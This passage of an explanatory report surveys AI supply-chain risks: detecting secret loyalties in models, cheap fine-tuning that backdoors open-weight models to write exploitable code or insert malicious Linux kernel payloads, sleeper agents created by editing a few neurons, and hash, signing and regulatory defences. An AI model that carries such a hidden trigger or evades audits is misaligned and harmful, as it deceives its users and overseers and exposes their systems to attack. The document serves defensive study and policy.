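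Testing for loyalty to named candidates takes little compute. Suppose 25 names cover the most worrying officials and executives, and adding every insider with access to training raises the total to 2,000. Lamerton and Roger collected 150 outputs per model for each level of knowledge. At that rate, testing all 2,000 names would take 300,000 outputs. But a name may not be enough, because their auditors rarely detected the loyalty when they knew the politician but not the condition.

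Defenders may have other advantages. They can carry out an attack themselves and study how the resulting model differs from a clean one. They can also compare models from different companies, which probably won't share a loyalty if an attacker needs an insider at each. If they trace an attempt to a person, that person is unlikely to be able to try again.

None of these is certain to help. A real attacker might use a different method, and for some backdoors it has been proven that no feasible test will work. If several companies collect the same poisoned web page, their models could end up with the same backdoor. Tracing an attack to a person also requires records that companies keep only in Plan A.

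Forethought's view depends on those records. It thinks defenders have a strong advantage in Plan A and attackers are in a much stronger position in Plan B. It also guesses that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. That looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors detected nothing unless they knew whom to ask about. A model that pursued its hidden goal all the time, which is one of Forethought's main worries, might be easier to catch.

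### Buyers who download a model

Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights, a description and perhaps a hash, but not the training data or logs. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed in posts on X that someone could poison such a model. According to Antipov, the poisoning took about an hour, less than $100 and ten training examples. The model then regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. It did so even on subjects that the examples hadn't covered.

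Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, emphasises how hard such a change is to detect, and TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) highlights the finding that larger models were easier to poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite some support for that finding from a study of 24 models, in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. But "regularly" is not a rate, so the demonstration is better evidence about the attack's cost than about how well it works.

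*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes five open-weight models that one person trained to insert a malicious payload when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In the test, the models did so every time and behaved normally on every other task. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics chip.

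In both demonstrations, the attacker had complete control of the fine-tuning, which is much easier than getting documents into somebody else's pretraining data. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that models poisoned through cheap fine-tuning are unlikely ever to reach production. This is a reasonable point about the leading commercial models, but it is less reassuring for a company that picks a fine-tuned model from a public website.

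In *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Semgrep argues that experts can always take apart a suspicious program, but nobody can reliably do the same with a model. It calls for independent auditors and provenance standards, though it notes that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Semgrep sells security tools and overstates how easy ordinary software is to inspect, but the contrast it draws between software and models is basically right.

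*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash. So buyers who compare their download's hash with the original publisher's will notice the difference. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that model-sharing platforms enforce signing, and in 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models.

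However, many people deliberately download modified copies, such as compressed versions that run on smaller computers, and these never match the original hash. A signature would show who modified the file, but not whether that person was honest. It also wouldn't help if the original publisher had trained the model on poisoned data.

The blog's stronger suggestion is to retrain the model from recorded data, as an equivalent of Wheeler's compiler test. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the data as well as the weights, as Ai2 does for parts of its Olmo training, and they would still face the cost and the rounding problem. Customers who use a model through the developer's servers can't even check a hash, and the developer can change the weights without telling them.

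Microsoft published two reports on these risks in November 2026. One, by Minnich and colleagues, covers poisoned datasets as well as poisoned checkpoints. A buyer who starts with a clean model can still poison it by fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset they downloaded. The other, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), covers direct edits to the weights. Microsoft's researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and found that leading AI agents could identify the anomalous edits. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

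Editing a few neurons is more like tampering with software than like poisoning data, because someone with the original file could compare the two versions, find the altered weights and restore them exactly.

### What official documents ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy recommends but does not require that publishers of web training datasets provide hashes and that downloaders check them. Checking hashes would not expose a page that was already poisoned when the publisher computed its hash. NIST also acknowledges that finding poison in a large dataset may be very difficult.

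In May 2025, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*, which deals more directly with records. It recommends tracking the origin of data in a signed, append-only ledger, checking hashes, and signing each revision. It also advises buyers to consider asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data. The guidance is voluntary. It concentrates on protecting the data and doesn't explain how an outsider could confirm that a developer trained a model on exactly what the ledger lists.

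Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. The article doesn't require a particular kind of log or any form of replay. A company that builds its product on another developer's model may have no access to the data used to train that model. Another part of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is too coarse for tracing a few hundred documents.

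Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks that give concrete technical guidance for every stage of a model's development. They point out that the research organisation RAND has produced a framework for preventing weight theft, but that nobody has produced one for preventing tampering.
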